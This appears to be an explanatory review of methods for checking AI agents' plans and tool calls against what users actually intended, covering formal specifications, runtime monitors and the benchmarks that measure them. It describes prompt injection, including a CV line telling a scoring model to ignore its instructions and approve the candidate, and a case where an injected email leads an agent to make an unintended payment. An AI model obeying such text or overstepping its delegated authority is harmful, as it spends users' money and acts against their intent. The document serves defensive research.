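# Verifying AI agents' plans and binding their actions to user intent

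## Agents, plans and the meaning of intent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions on outside systems. Each action, such as making a payment, querying a database or sending an email, is a *tool call*. The agent turns a user's short request into a series of tool calls, often without anyone reviewing each one. Several recent proposals use software to check whether those calls serve the request. Some prove properties of a whole plan before it runs. Others attach a signed statement of the user's intent to each action, so that the system receiving it, such as a bank or mail server, can compare the two. Both kinds draw on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, and on access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what.

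### How an agent acts

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use a cooking assistant to explain the basic loop. The user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, looks up what is in the pantry and orders the rest. At step *t* the model *f* receives the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and any stored memory *M*. Its next action is a random draw:

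*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Because the model's output is sampled at random, the same request can produce different actions on different days. After the outside system returns a result, both the action and its result are added to the record, and the loop starts again. The *trace* is the record of the calls the agent actually made, with their inputs and results.

A *plan* comes before the trace and describes the tool calls an agent will make. It may contain branches, such as "if the invoice has no order number, ask the manager". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, uses the simplest form, a finite sequence (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). A proof about a plan applies to the trace only if the agent follows the plan, and a separate mechanism must enforce this.

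Agents can call a large and growing number of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for just one standard, the Model Context Protocol.

### Why a valid login is not enough

Computer security separates *authentication*, which confirms who somebody is, from *authorisation*, which determines what they may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. Blurring it does limited harm in ordinary software, because a calendar app does only the few things its programmers wrote, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs. A permission such as "email.send" covers any message to any recipient for any reason. A valid credential therefore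 proves that a call comes from a known program but, as Surapani and colleagues stress, not that the call fits the current task.

Examining the call itself more closely doesn't settle the matter either. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the same instruction to delete the file with ID 13 is routine cleanup in one setting and destruction of data in another, depending on who asked and what they were trying to do.

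Sometimes the agent misreads the request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader might keep a single copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might drop every number that repeats and return [1, 3, 4]. Code based on the wrong reading can be corrected and rerun, but a payment may be harder to reverse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states the general requirement that an agent should infer helpful steps without inventing new authority. Ambiguous requests make helpful inference hard to distinguish from invented authority, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from filling in what the user left out.

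Other failures need an attacker. In *prompt injection*, an agent reads data containing text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A language model has no such channels because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, so David C thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed.

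When injected text triggers a tool call, it creates an old computer security problem called the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its authority. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user named the billing file as the output file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which it meant to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify which of two authorities it was using, but some applications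 soon needed more than two. Hardy argues that the proper solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would then have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same sequence of events starting in an inbox. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but omits the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The bank can authenticate the caller, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email started the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

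Engineers can repair an ordinary program like Tymshare's compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to constrain what the system can do with safeguards outside the model. Such a safeguard must compare the payment with some statement of what the user wanted.

### Four things called intent

An office manager types the request "Pay this month's invoices from approved suppliers, up to $5,000". She *wants* to settle the genuine bills, once each, within the month's budget. She *says* less than that, leaving out "once each", as most people would. A person or a model then writes a *specification*, a precise statement in logic or code of what a plan or trace must satisfy. Finally, the checker *evaluates* a number in an amount field and a yes or no in a supplier table.

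People use "intent" for all four, but strictly it means the first, what the person wants done. A *declared intent* is a written or structured statement of it that a checker can read.

When users state what they want, their most common mistake is to leave something out, and no program can detect the omission on its own. Lahiri observes that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

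A program can be proved to meet its specification even when the specification doesn't capture what the user asked for. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier doesn't have access to the English request, so it cannot detect the mismatch. One part of the paper's benchmark contains 182 mismatched pairs of request and specification, and all 182 pass verification. The pairs were chosen to do so, so the figure shows that verification offers no protection against these mismatches, but not how often they occur in practice. The invoice request could also be specified wrongly, since "up to $5,000" could limit each payment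 or the total.

The checker's data can also be wrong even when the specification is right. The checker looks up "approved supplier" in a table that may be months out of date. Worse, the agent itself may fill in the field. Surapani and colleagues warn that when the surrounding system cannot reliably supply facts such as an action's purpose or a file's sensitivity, access rules that depend on them either block too much or rely on facts from the model they are supposed to govern.

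### What a proof covers, and what a signature covers

*Formal verification* means proving that a mathematical description of a system, called a model, satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. It requires the model, the specification and a method of proof. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim as *M* ⊨ *P*, "*M* satisfies *P*". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) uses separate models for the system and its environment, and a verifier that answers yes or no. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which seeks such guarantees for advanced AI in general, uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In each case, the result is about the model, so it may not hold for the real system. For example, if the model assumes that the payment tool charges exactly the amount in the call, but the real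 tool adds a fee, the manager overspends even though the proof is valid.

In Lahiri's comparison, testing tries finitely many inputs, a runtime check covers each execution as it happens, and a proof covers every possible input. Two proof methods recur in work on agents. An *SMT solver* decides whether logical formulas over numbers, text and similar data can be true together. To prove a spending rule, an engineer uses the solver to look for a counterexample, which is a set of amounts that fits the plan but breaks the rule. If none exists, the rule holds for all amounts. *Model checking* explores every reachable state of a model and suits rules about order. Engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually", so they can express a rule like "a supplier check always comes before a payment" as a formula.

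Requirements come in two kinds, and the kind affects what a checker can catch. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) makes the distinction exact by treating a property *P* as a set of infinite runs, where a run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever.

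- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in *P*.

"Never pay a supplier who is not on the list" is a safety property, and a breach shows at a definite payment. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. No unfinished record refutes it, because the money might still go out tomorrow. Add a deadline and it turns into a safety property, with the breach at midnight on the last day. Safety alone is cheap, though: a system that sits still satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things remarks. (In AI research "safety" usually has a wider meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues say outright that they use it for the most important requirements of any kind.)

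To create a *digital signature*, the signer combines a document with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that document, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key's holder signed from proof that a human understood and intended the eventual effect, and they call the second an open problem. A model's probabilistic reasoning connects the task a person approves to the final tool call, and it leaves no cryptographic record. They argue that more cryptography won't help, and that either a person must review the consequential actions or formal methods must show that the action necessarily falls within the original instruction. This limit on what a signature proves applies to *intent tokens*, signed and short-lived credentials that tie an action to a declared intent, and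 to *mandates*, signed statements of what a user authorises an agent to buy or pay.

### Two payments that pass and a plan that fails

Suppose the manager means the $5,000 to be a total, and two invoices have arrived from approved suppliers. The payment system limits each action to $5,000.

| Step | Payment | Within the per-action limit? | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | Yes | $3,000 |
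| 2 | $2,500 | Yes | $5,500 |

The per-action rule checks that each payment satisfies *a*ᵢ ≤ 5,000, but the manager requires the total to satisfy *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ 5,000. The first condition does not imply the second, so the plan overspends by $500 even though every step passes.

Lowering the limit doesn't fix the rule. With a limit of $2,500 per payment, two payments can't exceed the total, but three can, and the system now refuses a single $3,000 invoice that the manager would gladly pay. Any rule that checks one payment at a time has this problem, because if two payments are each acceptable alone, a fair rule has to allow both, even if together they exceed the total.

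A checker that keeps a running total would stop the second payment, but only after $3,000 had left the account. Which supplier went unpaid would depend on the order of the invoices. Checking the whole plan first would reveal the problem while the manager could still choose which invoice to pay or raise the budget.

An agent's cumulative spending is easy to measure because dollars add up, but there is no obvious way to total its use of information. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where no rule forbids either step in isolation. They also describe an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts data and infers relationships that no single tool disclosed. They reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the cumulative use of information based on the original task. Dantas and colleagues, whose main search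 closed in May 2026, likewise found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task.

### From request to review

Work on the problem follows five stages in order: request, specification, check, enforcement and review. Dantas and colleagues organise their survey around the middle three, from specification to enforcement.

The *request* is the manager's sentence. The *specification* combines a precise version of that sentence with *policy*, the standing rules of an organisation or domain that apply whatever the user asks. For example, a company may forbid payments to new suppliers in their first week. Whoever writes such rules decides which intents the agent may serve. In the *check*, a program compares the plan, or a single call, with the specification.

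*Enforcement* holds the agent to the result. It usually relies on a *runtime monitor*, code outside the model that checks each proposed tool call and can block it. When one agent hands work to another, enforcement also needs *attenuation*, which means that each recipient gets no more authority than the giver had. The finance agent in the inbox example should have received only permission to read.

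*Review* means checking the trace after the agent has finished. One measure is *conformance*, the share of tasks that an agent completed or ended without breaking any specification. An agent that gives up on every invoice would score 100 per cent unless a specification required it to pay the invoices.

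## Turning a request into a formal specification

In recent systems, a language model translates a manager's request, such as "Pay this month's invoices from approved suppliers, up to $5,000", into a formula. The model receives the request, a list of the tools and facts that the formula may mention, and often a worked example. A parser then checks the formula's syntax, for instance that the brackets balance and that every name has a definition. If the parser finds an error, the software sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.

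Generating valid syntax works well. Dantas and colleagues report it in more than 90 per cent of translations into temporal logic. Checking whether a formula matches the request is much harder. A parser cannot do this, so a person, a second model or a solver has to test the meaning.

### Three readings of the invoice request

Suppose it is June and three invoices are waiting, all from approved suppliers:

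- the printer's, for $3,000, issued in June and due in June
- the caterer's, for $2,500, issued in June and due in July
- the cleaner's, for $1,800, issued in May and due in June

Besides the two readings of the $5,000 limit, "this month's invoices" could mean those issued this month or those due this month. That makes four combinations. Here are three of them as formulas, where *p* is any payment the agent makes, ∧ means "and" and Σ adds up all the payments:

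- Issued in June, $5,000 each: ∀*p* (approved(*p*) ∧ issued(*p*) = June ∧ amount(*p*) ≤ 5,000)
- Issued in June, $5,000 in total: ∀*p* (approved(*p*) ∧ issued(*p*) = June) ∧ Σ amount(*p*) ≤ 5,000
- Due in June, $5,000 in total: ∀*p* (approved(*p*) ∧ due(*p*) = June) ∧ Σ amount(*p*) ≤ 5,000

| Payments | Issued in June, $5,000 each | Issued in June, $5,000 in total | Due in June, $5,000 in total |
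|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Printer and caterer ($5,500) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Printer and cleaner ($4,800) | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Caterer, paid twice ($5,000) | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All three formulas parse. The manager wants to cap the total, which rules out the per-payment limit, but only she knows which month she meant.

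The double payment is a different kind of error, because none of the formulas includes the manager's unstated condition "once each". The due-date formula blocks the second payment to the caterer only because that invoice falls due in July, and it would allow the agent to pay the cleaner twice.

### RefineAct, a specification for each task

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) presents a system that writes a new specification for every instruction and checks the agent's tool calls against it. The specification is in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules and runs by searching for a proof. The paper's running example is the instruction "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000."

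A small model, GPT-4o-mini, first turns the instruction into a single goal called *transfer_money*, with Alice, 500 and 1,000 as parameters and a label, *balance_check*, for the safety requirement. A Prolog interpreter checks the syntax and allows up to three retries. A stronger model, o1, then breaks the goal into steps. Each step has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards:

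| Step | Tool call | Precondition | Postcondition | User must confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *check_balance* | None | *balance_known(B)* | No |
| 2 | *transfer_money* | *balance_known(B)* | *transfer_complete* | Yes |

The same model lists dangerous strings to look for in the agent's commands, such as "rm -rf /", which deletes everything on a disk. When the agent runs, a verifier intercepts each call. If the agent tries to transfer the money before checking the balance, the verifier blocks the call because nothing has established *balance_known(B)*, and prompts the agent to do the check.

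The printed steps leave out the user's condition. Step 2 requires the agent to know the balance, but neither step compares it with $1,000. An agent that finds $800 in the account could still send Alice $500, as long as the confirmation goes through. The syntax is valid and the verifier enforces the steps correctly, so only the person confirming the transfer could catch the mistake.

Batole and colleagues tested the system on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark that simulates tools such as banks, email and smart-home devices. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77 to 39 per cent, though only from 74 to 47 per cent for finance tasks. The average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Of the 1,081 actions the agents proposed, the verifier approved about half outright, sent 27 per cent back for revision, asked for confirmation on 21 per cent and rejected just under 1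 per cent. Most problems were steps in the wrong order or agents declaring the task finished too early. Agents corrected themselves in 68 per cent of the cases sent back. The whole process added about 20 seconds per task.

These gains are large, but it is hard to say how much of them comes from the specifications. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the verifier's feedback gave them hints from a plan written by o1, so some of the improvement may have come from the better model. The experiment measured outcomes, not how many of the 144 specifications were right. Batole and colleagues name mistranslation as the main threat to their results, because the verifier enforces the specification even when it doesn't match the user's goal. Enforcement is also incomplete, because when an agent uses up its three retries, its last proposed action goes ahead anyway, unless that action was to declare the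 task complete.

### How often models get the meaning right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for the whole field. Their main evidence is a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard input format for planning software. A *domain file* lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. A *problem file* gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

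*Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could write a problem file from a domain file and an English description. GPT-4o, with no worked examples, scored 24.8 per cent. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, scored 34.2 per cent after further training on the task. Yet 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's files parsed, and for 94.4 per cent a plan existed that reached the goal, so most of its wrong files passed both checks. For example, if the description specifies a tower of three blocks but the file specifies two, a planner can still produce a valid plan, but it will stack only two.

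The same problem can be written in many ways, so Zuo and colleagues needed an exact test of whether two descriptions mean the same thing. They turned each file into a graph of objects and facts and added any facts that the goal implied but left unstated. They looked for a one-to-one matching of objects that made the model's graph identical to the reference graph, and proved that this method gives the right answer. It works for three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

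An agent's checker needs rules about what must never happen, but the benchmark only tests descriptions of a situation and a goal. Many of the errors also came from models adding object types that the domain file didn't allow, probably because they had seen other versions of these well-known puzzles in training. A simple check against the domain file can catch that mistake, but it wouldn't catch a $5,000 limit applied to the wrong thing.

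The figures are also out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, allowing each model up to two repairs. It also included 60 problems involving time or numerical quantities. No test of equivalent meaning was available for these, so a translation counted as a match only if it had the same structure as the reference file, apart from object names.

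| Model | Planetarium, right meaning: no example | Planetarium, right meaning: one example | Time and numbers, strict match: no example | Time and numbers, strict match: one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

The problems in this sample were smaller than most of Planetarium's, so the scores are hard to compare directly with those from 2024. But GPT-4.1-mini scored about as badly on them as GPT-4o had on the full test, so most of the improvement must come from better models. Translation is close to solved for simple, clearly described planning problems.

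The invoice request includes dates and sums of money, so it looks more like the problems in the right-hand columns. Those low scores are lower bounds, because a correct translation with a different structure counts as a failure. Nobody has measured how many of these translations had the right meaning.

Cleanly worded descriptions also make the task easier. Most benchmark text comes from templates, and *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) found that accuracy fell as descriptions became more natural-sounding. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4 and 100 per cent accuracy for translation into temporal logic on two datasets, after strict filtering removed 48.43 per cent of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. A filter like that would probably have removed the invoice request, and ordinary users write requests like it all the time.

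The 2024 figures remain prominent because of the survey by Dantas and colleagues, so its method matters. They searched six databases, and one reviewer screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. In September 2026, three of them repeated the search and independently screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the repeated search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with 11 eligible papers that the survey had left out. All three raters rejected three papers on translating English into temporal logic because no agent was involved. The survey keeps them because much of its material on specification depends on them.

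Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for their own nine main claims on GRADE, a scale that medical reviewers use for certainty of evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The PDDL accuracy figure is one of the seven, and the newer results support its low rating.

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are hard to detect. When Rosa and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without an example, all 59 completed translations passed all their checks, including a review by a language model, but 4 had the wrong meaning. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* that GPT-5 sometimes wrote formal models that passed verification without fully capturing the plan.

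### Translating the same text several times

One defence is to have several models translate the same text independently and compare the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues (first released in November 2025), describes a commercial Amazon Web Services product that does this. The product checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy rather than checking an agent's actions, but the translation problem is the same.

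A language model first splits the policy into passages and turns each into variables and rules that an SMT solver can read. Software merges variables with the same meaning, and experts can then correct the rules. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise *P*, such as "the customer is a senior", and a conclusion *C*, such as "the customer may enter". The solver gives each pair a confidence score:

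confidence = (number of translations that imply "if *P* then *C*" without contradicting *P*) ÷ (number of translations)

By default all three translations must agree. The solver then tests whether the policy and the premise together force the conclusion to be true. If they don't, it produces one scenario where the conclusion holds and another where it fails.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. The solver finds that the visitor can get in by buying discounted credit first, which brings the total to just under $35.34. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

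An and colleagues' main result is 99.4 per cent "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals (10 of 1,689). A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. This one approved only 179 answers, so about 5.6 per cent of its approvals were wrong. They chose the measure because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often customers will receive a wrong approval. Someone relying on a particular approval, such as a manager whose agent is about to pay a bill, would care more about the 5.6 per cent.

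However, the system approved only 14.9 per cent of the valid answers. With a single translation it approved 28.0 per cent, but made 27 wrong approvals. Requiring translations to agree therefore removed almost two-thirds of the wrong approvals and nearly half of the right ones. This is tolerable for a chatbot, because the software can revise a doubtful answer or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. An agent under an equally strict check would stop for help on most legitimate payments.

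*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates medical-device requirements repeatedly and treats disagreement between the translations as a sign that the text is ambiguous. If two models translate the manager's limit as a cap on the total and a third translates it as a cap on each payment, a solver can produce the printer and caterer invoices as a case where the formulas differ, and the software can ask her about it. *NeuroSTAR* also compares rival formulas, but uses the differences to steer the models towards a single one. This helps when one model has made a mistake, but when the sentence has two meanings, it risks choosing one without asking the manager which she meant.

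Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is correct, because the models can make the same mistake. All three might leave out "once each" because the manager did. The formulas may also have no term for a fact that the rule depends on, which *NeuroSTAR* identifies as the main limitation in its study of driving laws. If the payment system has no field recording that an invoice has already been paid, no translation will produce a rule against paying it again.

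### Translating back, asking and testing

Another method, from Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translates a statement into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system works out which translation step failed and tries to repair only that step. The method needs no reference answer, so it can work on new text. Amrollahi and colleagues tested it on Texas's transportation code and its parks and wildlife code.

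The round trip can miss a mistake in the first translation. Suppose the model misreads the manager's limit as $5,000 per payment. Translating the formula back into English gives "no single payment may exceed $5,000", which accurately describes the wrong formula. Translating that sentence produces the same formula again, so the two formulas agree. The error shows only when someone compares the new English sentence with what the manager wanted.

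A system can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement. Dantas and colleagues describe two tools that do this, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL. In the invoice request, the question "Is $5,000 the limit for each payment or for all of them?" would settle half of the problem. Errors still occur, particularly with unfamiliar requirements, and if the model detects only one reading, nothing prompts a question. Answering questions also takes some of the time the user hoped to save by using an agent.

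Test cases make a formula easier to judge by replacing it with examples. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes *semantic self-verification*, in which a language model writes concrete examples of what the text means and a solver checks that the formula agrees with them. If the same model writes both the formula and the examples, one misreading can make both wrong. The examples also need to distinguish between possible readings of the text. Paying only the printer doesn't, because every reading in the table above allows it, but paying both the printer and the caterer distinguishes a total limit from a per-payment one.

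An and colleagues' service can generate test cases from the rules. The solver works out what the rules imply in each case, and a person decides whether that outcome is right. This avoids relying on a second translation, but the person still has to know the right outcome.

Some systems use another language model to compare the English with the formula. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 such judgments from GPT-4.1-mini by hand and agreed with only 13. The model had accepted 3 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 faithful ones. A stronger model would probably do better, but a model reviewer also missed the 4 wrong translations in the GPT-5.5 run.

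### Contradictory and empty rules

A solver can find some faults without any information about what anyone intended. It can test whether all the rules can be true together and whether each rule ever affects the result.

Contradictions are dangerous because, in standard logic, anything follows from them. If one rule forbids a payment and another requires it, a checker that doesn't look for contradictions can "prove" both that the payment is allowed and that it isn't. An and colleagues' service therefore looks for contradictions before it approves anything. They found one in the translation of an airline's refund policy. The policy first says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model had translated the general rule without its exceptions. When a test question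 described a passenger who had been denied boarding, the solver reported the situation as impossible and identified the two conflicting rules.

A *vacuous* rule is true only because it never applies. For example, "Every payment to a high-risk supplier needs a second signature" holds automatically if no supplier in the table is labeled "high-risk", so the rule looks like protection but blocks nothing. Checks for unused variables can find some vacuous rules, but a rule may also be vacuous because data is missing, which the solver cannot detect from the rules alone.

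These checks catch rules that are contradictory or block nothing, but they don't detect a rule that misstates the user's request. The invoice formulas above would all pass, because each is consistent and blocks some payments.

### People as reviewers

Every defence so far eventually depends on a person knowing what the request meant, and there is little evidence on how well people do this.

The best example is the same airline policy, whose rules An and colleagues corrected by hand with the help of their tools. With the corrected rules, wrong approvals on 62 test items fell from 2 to 0, and the share of valid answers that the system approved rose from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent. Only about a third of the tests were set aside during the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. The work took several person-hours, partly because it involved questions that the policy doesn't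 answer, such as whether a passenger whose flight leaves five hours late can claim a refund after travelling on it.

Several hours is reasonable for a policy that a company will use thousands of times, but not for a manager's one-time request. Long policies are a problem even for experts. An and colleagues' system produced 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. To help reviewers who can't read logic, the service displays rules in structured English. It builds these sentences from fixed templates, such as "if … then …", because a language model could introduce new errors when explaining the rules.

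Evidence about ordinary users is scarcer still. Dantas and colleagues mention a 12-participant study of a planning tool called VeriPlan, in which model checking improved users' satisfaction and the quality of their plans. Those results don't show whether a user would notice a wrong rule.

The RefineAct experiment does not fill the gap either. Its verifier triggered 231 confirmation requests over 144 tasks, but the software wrote the approval into the agent's record, so no person could object. In real use, a confirmation screen for the transfer to Alice would show the recipient, the amount and the reason for the request. The user would realise that anything was wrong only if they remembered the $1,000 condition and knew the current balance.

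## Proving a branching plan compliant before it runs

A confirmation screen appears when the agent is already partway through its task, and it shows the user a single action instead of the whole plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the plan before the agent acts. A language model writes a plan with branches for different situations, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through it obeys a set of rules. The agent then carries out the task while a monitor checks each tool call.

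RefineAct produces new rules for every instruction, while Soteria's rules apply to every request in a domain, such as an airline's customer service desk. He and colleagues drafted the rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand. Each of the three domains took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the output. They ended up with 24 rules for an airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for office and software work. Human review should catch many translation errors, but some remain in the airline rules.

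### Contracts and rules

Every tool *a* has a *contract* (*P*ₐ, *Q*ₐ), which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. RefineAct also uses preconditions and postconditions, but it attaches them to the steps of one task. A payment tool might have the precondition that the amount is positive, and a cancellation tool might have the postcondition that the reservation it returns has the status "cancelled".

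The rules apply to the trace, a list of calls (*a*₁, *x*₁, *r*₁), …, (*a*ₖ, *x*ₖ, *r*ₖ) that gives the tool, inputs and result of each. One airline rule forbids the agent to cancel a reservation until it has checked that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip:

∀*c*₁:Cancel ∃*c*₂:NoFlown (*c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂.reservation = *c*₁.reservation ∧ *c*₂.result = true)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ≺ means "happened before". Before each cancellation, the flown-flights check must have returned "true" for the same reservation.

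### The cancellation plan

Soteria's plans are *guarded transition systems*. A plan has a finite number of states, connected by transitions. Each transition has a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the agent can take it. A transition may also include one tool call and changes to the plan's variables. The plan ends in an *accepting* state if the agent has done the task, or in a *halting* state if it has stopped without doing it.

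He and colleagues give this example for a customer who wants to cancel a flight:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *lookup* | Get the reservation | *check_age* |
| *check_age* | Work out *hrs*, the hours since booking | *check_rules* |
| *check_rules* | None | *do_cancel* if *hrs* ≤ 24, or if the cabin is business class, or if the customer has insurance and the reason is health or weather; otherwise *not_permitted* |
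| *do_cancel* | Cancel the reservation | *done* |
| *done* | None | Accepting |
| *not_permitted* | None | Halting |

Suppose two customers ask to cancel. The first booked 20 hours ago, so the plan leads to *do_cancel*. The second booked 26 hours ago, in economy and without insurance, so the plan leads to *not_permitted*. Both results look reasonable even though the plan never calls the flown-flights check. If the first customer has already flown the outward leg, the agent will wrongly cancel the reservation.

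Some steps need judgement, such as choosing between flights. For these, the plan can leave a value for the language model to fill in later and set a condition on it, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats for the party. The verifier assumes the condition will hold, and the software checks it when the model supplies the value.

### Checking every path

Dafny treats *hrs* as a symbol for any possible number, rather than testing the plan with specific values such as 20 and 26 hours. It works through each path with a *symbolic state*, Σ, which collects everything that must be true at each point. After *lookup*, Σ contains the lookup tool's postcondition. The first branch out of *check_rules* adds the condition *hrs* ≤ 24, and the business-class branch adds *hrs* > 24 and the fact that the cabin is business class.

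The verifier then has to prove a series of formulas, called *verification conditions*. Suppose a transition with guard *g* calls tool *a* with inputs *x*. The verifier must prove that the inputs satisfy the tool's precondition:

Σ ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*x*)

It may then assume that the tool works as its contract describes. If the result is *r*, the next state starts with

Σ′ = Σ ∧ *g* ∧ *Q*ₐ(*x*, *r*)

A progress check deals with plans that could get stuck. In program verification, progress means that execution always has a next step, so in every state that isn't an ending, at least one guard must be true:

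Σ ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ

The state *check_rules* meets this requirement because its final "otherwise" covers every case the other branches leave out. Without it, the 26-hour-old booking would match no branch.

### Recording order and origin

The flown-flights rule concerns the history of the run, but Σ describes only the current values. Soteria therefore adds *ghost state*, which is bookkeeping that exists only in the proof, not in the running program. It has a step counter, a log for each tool that a rule mentions, and a record of where each variable's value came from. Each log entry contains the step number, inputs and result of one call.

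With the logs in place, "must come before" becomes a comparison of step numbers. At every ending of the plan, whether accepting or halting, Dafny must prove this assertion:

∀*i* ∃*j* (NoFlown[*j*].step < Cancel[*i*].step ∧ NoFlown[*j*].reservation = Cancel[*i*].reservation ∧ NoFlown[*j*].result = true)

Cancel[*i*] is entry *i* in the log of cancellations, and NoFlown[*j*] is entry *j* in the log of flown-flights checks. The two bookings give different results:

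| | Booked 20 hours ago | Booked 26 hours ago, economy, no insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | *done* | *not_permitted* |
| Entries in the cancellation log | 1 | 0 |
| Entries in the flown-flights log | 0 | 0 |
| Assertion | False | True, because the agent cancelled nothing |

Soteria rejects the plan if any path fails, before the agent has called any of the plan's tools. The planner then receives a message that identifies the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

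The model can repair the plan by adding a flown-flights check after *lookup*. The rule also requires the check to return "true", so the plan needs a guard that lets the agent continue only after that result. If the counter starts at 0, the check then happens at step 1 and the cancellation at step 3, and the assertion holds on every path.

An agent following the repaired plan may still refuse a customer who is entitled to cancel. The airline also allows cancellation when it has cancelled the flight itself, but the plan has no branch for that case. The verifier accepts the omission because the rules limit when the agent may cancel but never require it to cancel.

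Other rules require one value to derive from another. For example, a refund should come from the price in the reservation and not from a number that the model made up:

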